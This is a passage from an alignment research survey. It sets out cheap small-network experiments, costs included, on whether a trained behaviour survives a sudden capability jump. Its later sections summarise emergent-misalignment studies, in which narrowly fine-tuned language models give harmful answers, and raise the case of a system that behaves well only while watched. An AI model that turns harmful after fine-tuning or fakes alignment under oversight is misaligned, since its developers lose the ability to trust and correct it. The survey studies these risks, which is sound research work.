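POLCA is better at finding groups than at proving that the model learned them suddenly. Its formula dates a breakthrough to the moment when the curve bends most, and even a gradual curve has such a moment. In the addition task, 36 per cent of POLCA's groups had a "hidden breakthrough", which means only that this moment came, on average, after the overall loss had flattened. The plotted curves do show some abrupt changes, but people had to interpret the groups, and nobody altered a direction during training to see whether the skill disappeared. The method also needs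 frequent snapshots and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute, and one direction can mix several skills. A deep linear network would be a good further test because its modes and the times at which it learns them are already known.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, λ, comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many different weights give the same function. It measures how flat the loss is around a solution. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε approaches zero, so a smaller λ means a flatter solution. With a single weight w, λ is 1/2 for the loss w², where the volume is proportional to ε^(1/2), and 1/4 for the loss w⁴, where it is proportional to ε^(1/4). An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in d weights has λ = d/2.

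In *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), Lau, Furman and colleagues estimate λ by letting the weights wander near a solution under noisy gradient steps, with a pull back towards the start. If n is the number of examples, the estimate is

λ ≈ (n / ln n) · (average loss while wandering − loss at the solution).

Estimating λ doesn't require knowing what the network has learned. The estimates can be checked in deep linear networks, which are among the few networks with an exact formula for λ. For two 10-by-10 weight matrices, λ is 37.5 if the correct solution has rank 0, 40, 42 and 44 for ranks 1, 2 and 3, and 50 at full rank. An ordinary minimum with the same 200 weights would have λ = 100. Lau and colleagues' estimates closely matched the exact values in linear networks of up to 100 million weights.

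In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues tracked the coefficient through the training of a small attention-only language model and used its changes to divide training into stages. The model learned common word pairs, then longer fixed phrases, and later formed induction heads.

The coefficient is a single number for the whole network, so it cannot identify what changed, and opposite changes could cancel out. Its theory applies at a minimum of the loss, but on a plateau near a saddle point the wandering weights can move to lower loss, which can even make the estimate negative. The comparison with exact values used finished solutions, so it does not show that the estimate is reliable during the plateau, when an experimenter would most want a warning.

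## What each experiment costs to run

An alignment experiment on a small network needs many runs, because a single pair of networks could differ by luck. A standard estimate of the compute for one run is

operations ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training examples).

Parameters are the weights and any other numbers that training adjusts. An example counts again each time the network trains on it. Producing an output takes one multiplication and one addition per weight for each example. Computing the gradient takes about four more operations per weight, two to find how the weight affects the error and two to pass the error back to the previous layer. A transformer applies most of its weights to every token, so its formula uses the number of tokens instead of examples.

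### The arithmetic for one run

A linear network with L matrices, hidden width w, n₀ inputs and n₁ outputs has n₀w + (L − 2)w² + wn₁ parameters. With four matrices, a width of 100, and 10 inputs and outputs, that makes 1,000 + 20,000 + 1,000 = 22,000. Jacot and colleagues trained such a network on 100 examples for 1.5 million steps, using every example at each step:

6 × 22,000 × 100 × 1,500,000 ≈ 2 × 10¹³ operations.

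The two-matrix network of width 50 had 1,000 parameters and ran for 100,000 steps, which took about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations. The deeper network ran for 15 times as many steps, even though its starting weights were 25 times larger.

Both figures could be lower. The training run depends on the data only through its correlation matrices, so ten examples constructed to have the same matrices can replace the 100 and give exactly the same run. For a network with two weight matrices and aligned starting weights, the formula can replace training. Evaluating it for ten modes at 1,000 points in time takes well under a million operations.

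For sparse parity with 50 inputs and 100 hidden units, the network has 5,000 weights in its first layer, 100 biases and 100 output weights. A run of 100,000 steps, the limit that Barak and colleagues set in their main experiments, with 32 fresh examples per step, takes

6 × 5,200 × 32 × 100,000 ≈ 10¹¹ operations.

Matrix completion takes far more compute. In Gopalani and colleagues' standard run, BERT trains for 50,000 steps, each on 256 matrices of 49 entries, for a total of 627 million tokens. Their paper doesn't give the width of the main network (the length of its internal vectors). The compute depends heavily on this width, because a transformer layer of width d has about 12d² parameters. Widths of 64 and 128 gave worse results, so the main network's width is plausibly about 256 or more. The usual width for BERT is 768.

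| Width | Parameters in four layers | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3.1 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 768 | 28 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |

These figures leave out the comparison of positions inside each attention head, which adds only 1 to 3 per cent for such short inputs. They also leave out the table of about 2,000 number embeddings, because looking up an entry requires no multiplication.

A million parity runs would thus take about as many operations as one matrix-completion run at width 768.

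Training a transformer on Gopalani and Hu's task of summing neighbouring numbers produces a jump with much less compute than matrix completion. Each sequence has 33 tokens, and each step uses 256 sequences. If we assume a width of 256 and a generous 1,000 steps, a run of their one-layer network takes 4 × 10¹³ operations, about 300 times fewer than the matrix-completion run that uses less compute.

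The two usual choices, grokking and induction heads, provide a baseline. A typical grokking run trains a one-layer transformer of width 128, with about 200,000 parameters, on 30 per cent of the sums modulo 113. This training set has 3,830 examples of three tokens each, and the run passes over it 40,000 times, for a total of 460 million tokens and 5.5 × 10¹⁴ operations. For induction heads, a reasonable small run trains a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters on 5 billion tokens of text, which takes 9 × 10¹⁶ operations.

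Grokking costs more to run than sparse parity or a deep linear network, but matrix completion costs 20 to 200 times as much as grokking. At width 768, matrix completion costs about as much as the induction-head run, so its advantage over language data is a cleaner task rather than a lower cost.

### Time and money

This section converts operation counts into time and rental cost by assuming that a laptop performs 10¹¹ useful operations per second, and that a rented GPU performs 10¹³ and costs $2 an hour. These are round figures for planning. GPUs can be much faster on large networks. Rental prices vary, and every rental cost below scales in proportion to the hourly price.

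Very small networks also have a fixed overhead per step, because the software takes time to start each calculation, however small. If this overhead is one millisecond per step, a parity run on a laptop takes about one second of arithmetic and 100 seconds of overhead, so a faster processor hardly shortens the run.

An experimenter can save time by stacking the weights of 100 parity networks with different random seeds into one large array and updating them together. The overhead stays at 100 seconds and the arithmetic rises to 100 seconds, so a laptop can finish all 100 runs in a little over three minutes. Stacking saves almost no time on matrix completion, where arithmetic already takes nearly all the time.

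### How the cost grows with difficulty

In a two-matrix linear network, making all the starting weights ten times smaller lengthens the plateau by only 2,300 steps, or about two seconds, for a mode of strength 1 at a learning rate of 0.001. In a four-matrix network, the same change makes the first plateau about 100 times longer, so a half-hour run could become a two-day run.

The amount of computation also depends on the task. In another experiment, Jacot and colleagues trained four matrices of width 100 for 50,000 steps on a task with modes of strength 10 to 50. That takes about 6 × 10¹¹ operations, some 30 times fewer than their longer run.

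Widening a four-matrix linear network from 100 to 1,000 units multiplies its parameter count by 92, but Jacot and colleagues found less variation between random seeds as width increased. This is useful to an experimenter who needs to know when the jump will come, though with very small starting weights the wider network also takes longer to reach it.

In theory, the computation needed to learn a parity of k out of n inputs grows roughly as n^k. Doubling n multiplies it by 8 when k = 3 and by 16 when k = 4. Going from k = 3 to k = 4 at n = 50 multiplies it by about 50. These factors are probably too low for large n, where Barak and colleagues measured a higher exponent.

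In matrix completion, the compute per step is proportional to the number of entries, so a 10-by-10 matrix takes twice as much as a 7-by-7 one, and a 15-by-15 matrix takes 4.6 times as much as the 7-by-7. Higher-rank matrices also need more steps because the jump comes later. Gopalani and colleagues trained a 12-layer network on 10-by-10 matrices. At width 768, 50,000 steps of that training would take 18 hours on the assumed GPU and cost $36. Smaller matrices of rank 1 are a better choice on a small budget.

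### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the experimenter compares runs in which the jump happens with control runs in which it does not, and records whether the second behaviour survives. If the true survival rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed in each condition is about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The constant 7.85 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

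| Survival without the jump | Survival with the jump | Runs in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 17 |
| 90% | 70% | 59 |
| 90% | 80% | 197 |
| 90% | 85% | 683 |

Any of these set-ups is practical for detecting a large effect. Detecting a drop from 90 to 80 per cent takes 394 runs in total, which would cost about $2,300 for matrix completion at width 768 and $270 at width 256. With parity, 394 runs take less than ten minutes on a laptop.

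Measuring the strength of the behaviour, instead of only whether it survived, usually reduces the number of runs needed. If the jump changes the average strength by d standard deviations, each condition needs about 15.7/d² runs, or 63 for a change of half a standard deviation.

Pairing the runs can save more compute. The experimenter copies a network just before its jump, then lets one copy go ahead and holds the other back. Both copies have the same starting weights and training history, which removes much of the random variation from the comparison. If the results within pairs have a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives about 13 pairs to detect the same half-standard-deviation change, but it slightly underestimates the number needed in small samples, so the experimenter should add a few more. The plateau also has to be trained only once per pair.

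The spread in jump times also affects the budget, especially for parity, which has a long tail of late jumps. A training limit set at the median jump time would stop half the runs before they jumped, and a limit long enough for 95 per cent of runs would still leave about three unfinished in a group of 59. Dropping these runs while keeping all the controls could bias the comparison, because slow networks may differ from fast ones in other ways. If each run is paired with a control, experimenters can drop both.

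The minimum success rate in Barak and colleagues' main experiments was one run in five. At that rate, getting 59 jumps takes about 295 runs. Settings that work nearly every time require far fewer runs.

A pilot of about 20 runs would estimate the standard deviation of the jump time to within roughly 16 per cent, or less precisely if the distribution has a long tail. The pilot matters most for matrix completion, because Gopalani and colleagues give no figures for how much the jump time varies between seeds. The pilot would cost about $120 at width 768.

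### Snapshots and storage

A snapshot of a network takes four bytes per parameter, or about 21 kilobytes for the parity network and 120 megabytes for the wider BERT. A comparison of two conditions, with 59 runs per condition and 100 snapshots per run, would take a quarter of a gigabyte for the parity network and 1.4 terabytes for BERT. Adam keeps two extra numbers for every weight, and a snapshot must include them if training is to resume as though it had never stopped, which triples the storage.

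For the large network, it makes more sense to record the progress measure and the second behaviour every few steps and save full snapshots only around the jump. Ten snapshots per run would reduce the 1.4 terabytes to 140 gigabytes. This works only if the progress measure changes early enough before the jump. Otherwise the experimenter has to save snapshots frequently and later delete those far from the jump.

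### Researcher time

For all the small set-ups, researchers' time costs more than computing. If a researcher's time costs $75 an hour, a 40-hour week costs $3,000, which is more than the cost of the 394 full-width matrix completion runs.

A linear network or a parity network takes a few dozen lines of code. The analysis is equally short, requiring a singular value decomposition for the linear network and a look at the weights at the hidden positions for the parity network. Matrix completion needs more tools, including ones to disable attention heads, swap activations between inputs and fit probes. Gopalani and colleagues have published their code, as have Gopalani and Hu, which should save days of work. Grokking and induction heads have an advantage not reflected in the compute figures, because many researchers have already analyzed such networks and shared their methods.

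Cheap runs help most in the search for good training settings. A search like Barak and colleagues', with 25 trials at each of four learning rates, takes minutes on a laptop for one parity set-up. For matrix completion at width 768, it would take one GPU 12 days and cost about $600. Adding a second behaviour means repeating part of the search, since the experimenter also has to choose how long and how strongly to train it. Each attempt at matrix completion takes hours, so it is sensible to work out the design first on parity or a linear network, where a researcher can try more than one idea in an afternoon.

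### Costs side by side

The table uses the speeds and price assumed above. The last two columns are for 118 runs with 100 snapshots each, which is enough runs to detect a drop in survival from 90 to 70 per cent. The rental figures apply if the experimenter stacks the copies of every network except BERT and the induction-head model.

| Set-up | Operations per run | One run on a laptop | One run on a GPU | GPU rental for 118 runs | Storage for 118 runs |
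|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear network, aligned start, formula only | under 10⁶ | instant | not needed | none | none |
| Linear network, two matrices | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | $0.06 | 0.05 GB |
| Linear network, four matrices | 2 × 10¹³ | 28 minutes | 25 minutes | $1 | 1 GB |
| Sparse parity, (50, 3) | 10¹¹ | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | $0.06 | 0.25 GB |
| Sums of neighbours, one-layer transformer | 4 × 10¹³ | 7 minutes | 5 seconds | $0.30 | 40 GB |
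| Matrix completion, width 256 | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 33 hours | 21 minutes | $80 | 170 GB |
| Matrix completion, width 768 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 12 days | 3 hours | $700 | 1,400 GB |
| Grokking, modular addition | 5.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 hours | 2 minutes | $4 | 11 GB |
| Induction heads, small language model | 9 × 10¹⁶ | 10 days | 2.5 hours | $590 | 140 GB |

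## Following a second trained behaviour through a jump

To test whether a trained behaviour survives a sudden gain in capability, an experimenter has to train the behaviour first, let the capability jump, and compare the result with a control run that had no jump. A search found no such experiments in sparse parity, matrix completion or deep linear networks. The search was broad but not exhaustive, so it may have missed experiments described in other terms. In matrix completion, the nearest evidence is that Gopalani and colleagues' BERT kept copying visible entries through its jump, though training rewarded this copying throughout.

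Researchers have studied how two learned things share one network, in both parity and linear networks. Their results help design the missing experiment and, in the linear case, make it possible to calculate its outcome exactly.

### An easy parity beside a hard one

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained networks on strings that contain two parities at separate positions. The longer parity always matches the label. The shorter one is misleading because it matches the label in only a fraction r of the examples. In a typical run, the long parity covered ten positions, the short one covered four, and r was 0.9. The network had two layers and 100 hidden units, and was trained on fresh examples throughout.

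They measured how closely the network's answers followed each parity on balanced data, where the two parities are unrelated. They also retrained only the output weights to see whether the hidden layer still contained each parity, which can reveal a feature the network has kept but no longer uses.

The network learned the short parity first, then the long one. Partial agreement multiplies the short parity's Fourier gap by 2r − 1, which is 0.8 here, but its shortness more than offsets this reduction. The hidden neurons split into two groups, one that stayed on the short parity's positions and one that slowly built up weight on the long parity's. When r was high, the hidden layer still contained the short parity after much more training, even with regularisation, which penalises large weights. At r = 0.6, the short parity faded as the network learned the long one.

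The short parity also delays the long one. Once the network has made the best use of the short parity, it is right with confidence r. Its remaining error is 1 − r on the examples where the parities agree and r on the others, so the average is

r(1 − r) + (1 − r)r = 2r(1 − r).

Without the short parity, the average error would be ½, so the gradient towards the long parity is 4r(1 − r) times its normal size. This factor is 0.36 at r = 0.9 and 0.04 at r = 0.99. Qiu and colleagues derive it by assuming that a separate part of the network has already learned the short parity. In their runs, the delay in learning the long parity was small until r passed a threshold and then grew steeply, but the network eventually learned it perfectly even at r = 0.99.

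Training was still rewarding the short parity, so its survival is less encouraging for alignment than it looks. Suppose the network adds two signals, one for each parity, and r = 0.9. Before the network has learned the long parity, the weight on the short one that minimises the loss is ln 9, about 2.2. As confidence in the long parity grows, the best weight falls only to about 1.1. The network also learned both parities from the same data, with neither installed in advance.

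*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared ordinary networks with transformers on data containing several noisy parities. In one experiment, five easy parities each agreed with the label 60 per cent of the time, and a sixth, whose difficulty could be adjusted, always agreed with it. With 8,000 training examples, both kinds of network usually failed to use the sixth parity once its block of input reached 10 bits. Fresh examples helped the ordinary networks but often made the transformers worse. The paper's results are final accuracies, so they do not show whether a network kept the easy parities after learning the hard one. They suggest using an ordinary network as a parity host, because easy features can prevent a transformer from jumping.

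#### An experiment on parity

The network could have two outputs that share a hidden layer. The first output learns the main task, a (50, 3) parity. The second learns the second behaviour, the product of the signs at two other positions. The experimenter trains the second output alone until it is always right, then stops rewarding it and begins training the first. The experimenter has to confirm in a pilot run that the main task still has a plateau after this preparation.

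The control starts from the same weights but gets random labels on its first output, so it never jumps. In both conditions, the experimenter records the accuracy of the second output and the weights at all five relevant positions from before the jump until well after it.

If the second output fails only in the runs that jump, that would show that learning the new capability damages existing behaviour. If it decays equally in both conditions, that would point to ordinary forgetting. If it survives in both, the result would be hard to interpret, because the two parities might use different neurons, as they did in Qiu and colleagues' networks.

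The experimenter can make the test harder by using a narrower network or by training the second behaviour into the neurons that computed the parity in a trial run, as Edelman and colleagues' results suggest. Training the second behaviour first changes the starting weights, so a pilot also has to check that these neurons still learn the parity.

### Linear networks with earlier training

The exact solution for deep linear networks assumed that the weights start near zero. In *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, Braun, Dominé and colleagues solve the two-matrix case starting from the weights learned on an earlier task. They still assume whitened inputs and balanced layers.

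As a result, the network forgets the first task completely. If training on a second task runs to the end, the loss on the first is half the sum of the squared differences between the two tasks' correlation matrices, plus a constant. This loss doesn't depend on the path training takes, so the experimenter can calculate it before training starts.

The objection that a behaviour lost during a jump is just ordinary forgetting has some force. If an installed mode has strength 1 and the new data call for no response to its input pattern, its strength follows da/dt = −2a², so a = 1/(1 + 2t). A new mode of strength 2 that starts at 10⁻⁸ is half learned at time 4.8. By then the installed mode has fallen to 0.09, and it would have fallen that far without any jump.

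A control can separate the two causes, and a jump can also disturb a behaviour that the data still support. Two modes are enough to show this.

#### A worked example with two modes

Let a₁ be the strength of the installed mode and a₂ that of the new one. A third number, b, measures cross-coupling, which is how strongly the input pattern of one mode produces the output pattern of the other. These numbers form a matrix M with a₁ and a₂ on the diagonal and b in the other two places. Braun and colleagues' solution is simplest for its inverse, N:

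N₁₁(t) = 1/s₁ + [N₁₁(0) − 1/s₁]e^(−2s₁t)

N₂₂(t) = 1/s₂ + [N₂₂(0) − 1/s₂]e^(−2s₂t)

N₁₂(t) = N₁₂(0)e^(−(s₁ + s₂)t)

Inverting N gives the strengths at any time. If b starts at zero, it stays zero, and each mode follows its own S-shaped curve.

Suppose the installed mode has s₁ = 1 and is fully learned, and the new mode has s₂ = 2. The new training data contain both modes, so training rewards the installed behaviour throughout. The part of the network that the installed behaviour does not use has a strength of 10⁻⁸.

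In the first case, the two modes have separate input and output patterns, and b is zero. In the second, earlier training taught the behaviour at an angle of just under 6 degrees to its mode in the new data, on both the input and the output side. One per cent of its strength lies in the new mode, so a₁ = 0.99, a₂ = 0.01 and b is about 0.1.

| Time | New mode, separate | Installed mode, separate | New mode, 1% overlap | Installed mode, 1% overlap |
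|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁸ | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.00003 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1.42 | 1.00 | 1.98 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The jump leaves the installed mode untouched when the patterns are separate, but with a 1 per cent overlap the installed mode almost disappears and then comes back. The overlap makes both modes run through the one strong direction that the hidden layer starts with. The new mode is stronger, so training turns that direction towards it. The installed mode then has to grow again from the nearly empty part of the network, so it goes through its own plateau and jump.

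The loss falls throughout, so an experimenter who looked only at the loss or the finished network would conclude that the behaviour had survived without trouble.

A weaker new mode does not disrupt the installed mode in this way. If the installed mode has strength 2 and the new one has strength 1, the same overlap leaves the installed mode between 1.98 and 2.00 throughout. Training removes the overlap early, and the new mode jumps at time 9.2, as it would if the patterns did not overlap.

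The size of the dip depends on how empty the rest of the network is. If δ is the share of overlap and ε the strength left in the unused part, the installed mode in the first example falls to about

1 / (1 + 0.35δ/√ε).

An overlap of only 0.01 per cent is enough to temporarily weaken the behaviour by a quarter at ε = 10⁻⁸, compared with 1 per cent at ε = 10⁻⁴. The small starting weights that produce clean plateaus therefore also make a shared direction more harmful.

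The calculation may not carry over to nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues compared their forgetting formula with tanh and ReLU networks, which typically forgot more than linear ones, and the formula did not predict how much. The layers of these nonlinear networks quickly became unbalanced, which violates one of the formula's assumptions.

#### An experiment on linear networks

The worked example can also be run as an experiment. The experimenter trains the network on the first mode alone, then switches to data containing both modes. In one group of runs the modes have separate patterns, and in another their patterns overlap by a chosen amount. In the control, the experimenter sets the weights a₂ and b to exactly zero at the switch. The new mode then has nothing to grow from, so the network trains on the same data for the same time without jumping. Rounding errors would eventually restart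 the growth, so the experimenter needs to reset these weights to zero occasionally.

The strengths a₁, a₂ and b should be recorded at short intervals, because widely spaced snapshots can miss the dip entirely. Theory predicts every curve in the linear runs, so these runs mainly test the measuring method. Repeating them with random starting weights, sampling noise and finally nonlinear units would be more informative, because it would show where the prediction fails.

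The new task should not demand the opposite of the installed behaviour. Braun and colleagues prove that a balanced linear network asked to reverse a learned response converges to a saddle point at zero and stays there. In simulations, rounding errors free it, but only after a long delay that could be mistaken for an effect of the jump. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) extends the solution to unbalanced networks, whose layers differ in weight size, and proves that reversal then succeeds. But a large imbalance makes a network a poor host, because it replaces the S-shaped learning curves with smooth exponential ones and so removes the jump. Forgetting can occur at any degree of imbalance.

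#### Critical periods

In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) trained a linear network with two parallel pathways, each with four weight matrices, whose outputs were added together. They stopped one pathway from learning for 150 epochs at different points in training. When the block came at the start, the other pathway learned every mode and kept them all. A block starting at epoch 400 affected only the modes that the network had not yet learned, and one starting at epoch 750 changed almost nothing.

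Learned modes therefore did not change while later modes jumped, which agrees with the worked example when patterns are separate. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) attributes the early effect to competition around an artificial defect, and distinguishes it from a network's gradual loss of the ability to learn. An ordinary host has no such defect, so there is no reason to expect it to have this kind of critical period.

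A second experiment by Kleinman and colleagues used the linear form of matrix completion, with 2,000 visible entries of a 100-by-100 matrix. They trained networks first on a matrix of rank 10 and then on another of rank 5. A three-matrix network trained only on the second matrix completed it almost perfectly, with an error of 0.0001. Training for a long time on the first matrix beforehand increased the error, because the network could fit the new entries without losing the extra modes it had learned. The harm did not appear if the switch came early, if the first matrix had rank 2 or 5, or if at least 3,000 entries were visible.

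In this case the old learning damaged the new capability. An experimenter who wants to follow a second behaviour through a jump also has to rule this out, because a complicated behaviour might disrupt the jump.

The same result is relevant to the objection that linear networks cannot generalise in new ways. With whitened inputs and complete data, the data alone determine the final solution, so a linear host can show only the path to it. With missing entries, many solutions fit, and which one the network reaches depends on its history. Dominé and colleagues also found a simple form of generalisation. They trained a network on a hierarchy of living things, then on a new feature of a single item while holding its other weights fixed. With balanced layers, the network extended the feature to related items.

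That answers only part of the objection. A linear network just multiplies its input by a matrix, so it cannot apply an old skill to a new kind of problem. Testing the worry that capabilities generalise further than alignment therefore requires a nonlinear network.

### An experiment on matrix completion

BERT's task can be used to test what happens when the new capability and the old behaviour call for different answers at the same entry. In addition to the usual token for a hidden entry, the experimenter adds a token that marks an entry as protected. The network has to answer 5 at every protected entry, whatever the true value is. True values lie between −2 and 2, so the two answers are easy to tell apart.

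The network can learn this rule on the plateau, because the rule depends only on the token at that position and needs no attention to the rest of the matrix. Once the network follows the rule reliably, the experimenter removes protected entries from the training data and waits for the jump. Without weight decay, the new token's embedding then stays fixed, so any change in the behaviour must come from weights shared with the rest of the network.

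The network cannot fill in a missing entry until the jump, so before then it gives up no correct answers by following the rule. From the plateau to the end of training, the experiment repeatedly measures how often the network answers 5 at a protected entry and how often it gives the true value.

For the control, the experimenter forces every head to spread its attention equally from the moment the protected entries disappear. Gopalani and colleagues found that uniform attention made no difference to the network during the plateau, and it prevents the network from learning the attention patterns that completion needs. But it also keeps the rest of the network more fixed than an ideal control would. A second control that only delays the jump, by raising the attention temperature, would show how much this matters.

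If the network still answers 5, the restriction has carried over to a capability the network learned later. If it gives the true value, the capability has spread to the protected entries, where it was not supposed to apply, which is a small version of what Soares fears. Any other answer would mean that the jump had damaged the rule without the new skill replacing it. Further runs could keep protected entries in 1 per cent of the training data, to find out how little rehearsal is enough to preserve the rule.

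### Language models that turn harmful during fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment occurs when a language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured the effect after fine-tuning on medicine, finance and sports. The models gave eight answers to each of 168 prompts outside those subjects, and 27 to 35 per cent of the answers were misaligned.

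According to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), Turner and colleagues' *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour. Turner and colleagues trained only a single rank-1 adapter, a very small set of weights added to the model, which made it possible to look for the transition inside the adapter.

Rao and colleagues looked again for a sudden transition in Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again, and also ran the opposite order. At every 25th checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, they drew 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another language model grade them. They also tracked the direction the adapter's weights were moving, since a sudden turn would suggest a transition.

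Rao and colleagues reproduced the misalignment but found no turn in the adapter's direction that reliably came with it. The adapter turned sharply at about step 200 of the first phase, but the rate of misaligned answers did not follow, and the later phases had no comparable turn. At first, 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment and protect the model against further bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the lengths were matched, bad advice could misalign the model again. These results come from one model and mainly one data set, so they weaken the case for a reproducible internal transition without ruling one out.

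The case also differs from the experiment that alignment researchers want. If anything appears suddenly, it is the misbehaviour, and the model does not gain a major capability at that moment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models master the fine-tuning task before they become misaligned, and that stopping early usually prevents the misalignment while keeping over 90 per cent of the performance on the task. In those models the new skill and the old good behaviour coexisted for a while before further training damaged the behaviour. Only 2 of the 12 open models tested became misaligned consistently.

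Ordinary forgetting is a possible explanation here too. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes that later training can overwrite safety behaviour from earlier stages. If forgetting is the cause, developers have a more familiar remedy. Mixing some of the old training data into the new may be enough, without predicting a jump.

### Networks without goals

The most serious objection to all three designs is that these networks lack the goals that Soares's argument requires and have no awareness of being trained. A more sophisticated system might behave well in training because it knows its developers are watching, and stop when it believes they are not. Results from a parity network could not show that such a system is safe.

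A small network can still provide a baseline for how much of a trained behaviour disappears without any resistance or pretence. If the small network loses little of the behaviour and a large model loses far more under a comparable test, interference between shared weights becomes a less likely explanation for the difference.

Small networks' lack of awareness also makes their results easier to interpret. When a parity network keeps its second behaviour, researchers don't need to ask whether it is pretending, which is the first question they would have to ask about a large language model.
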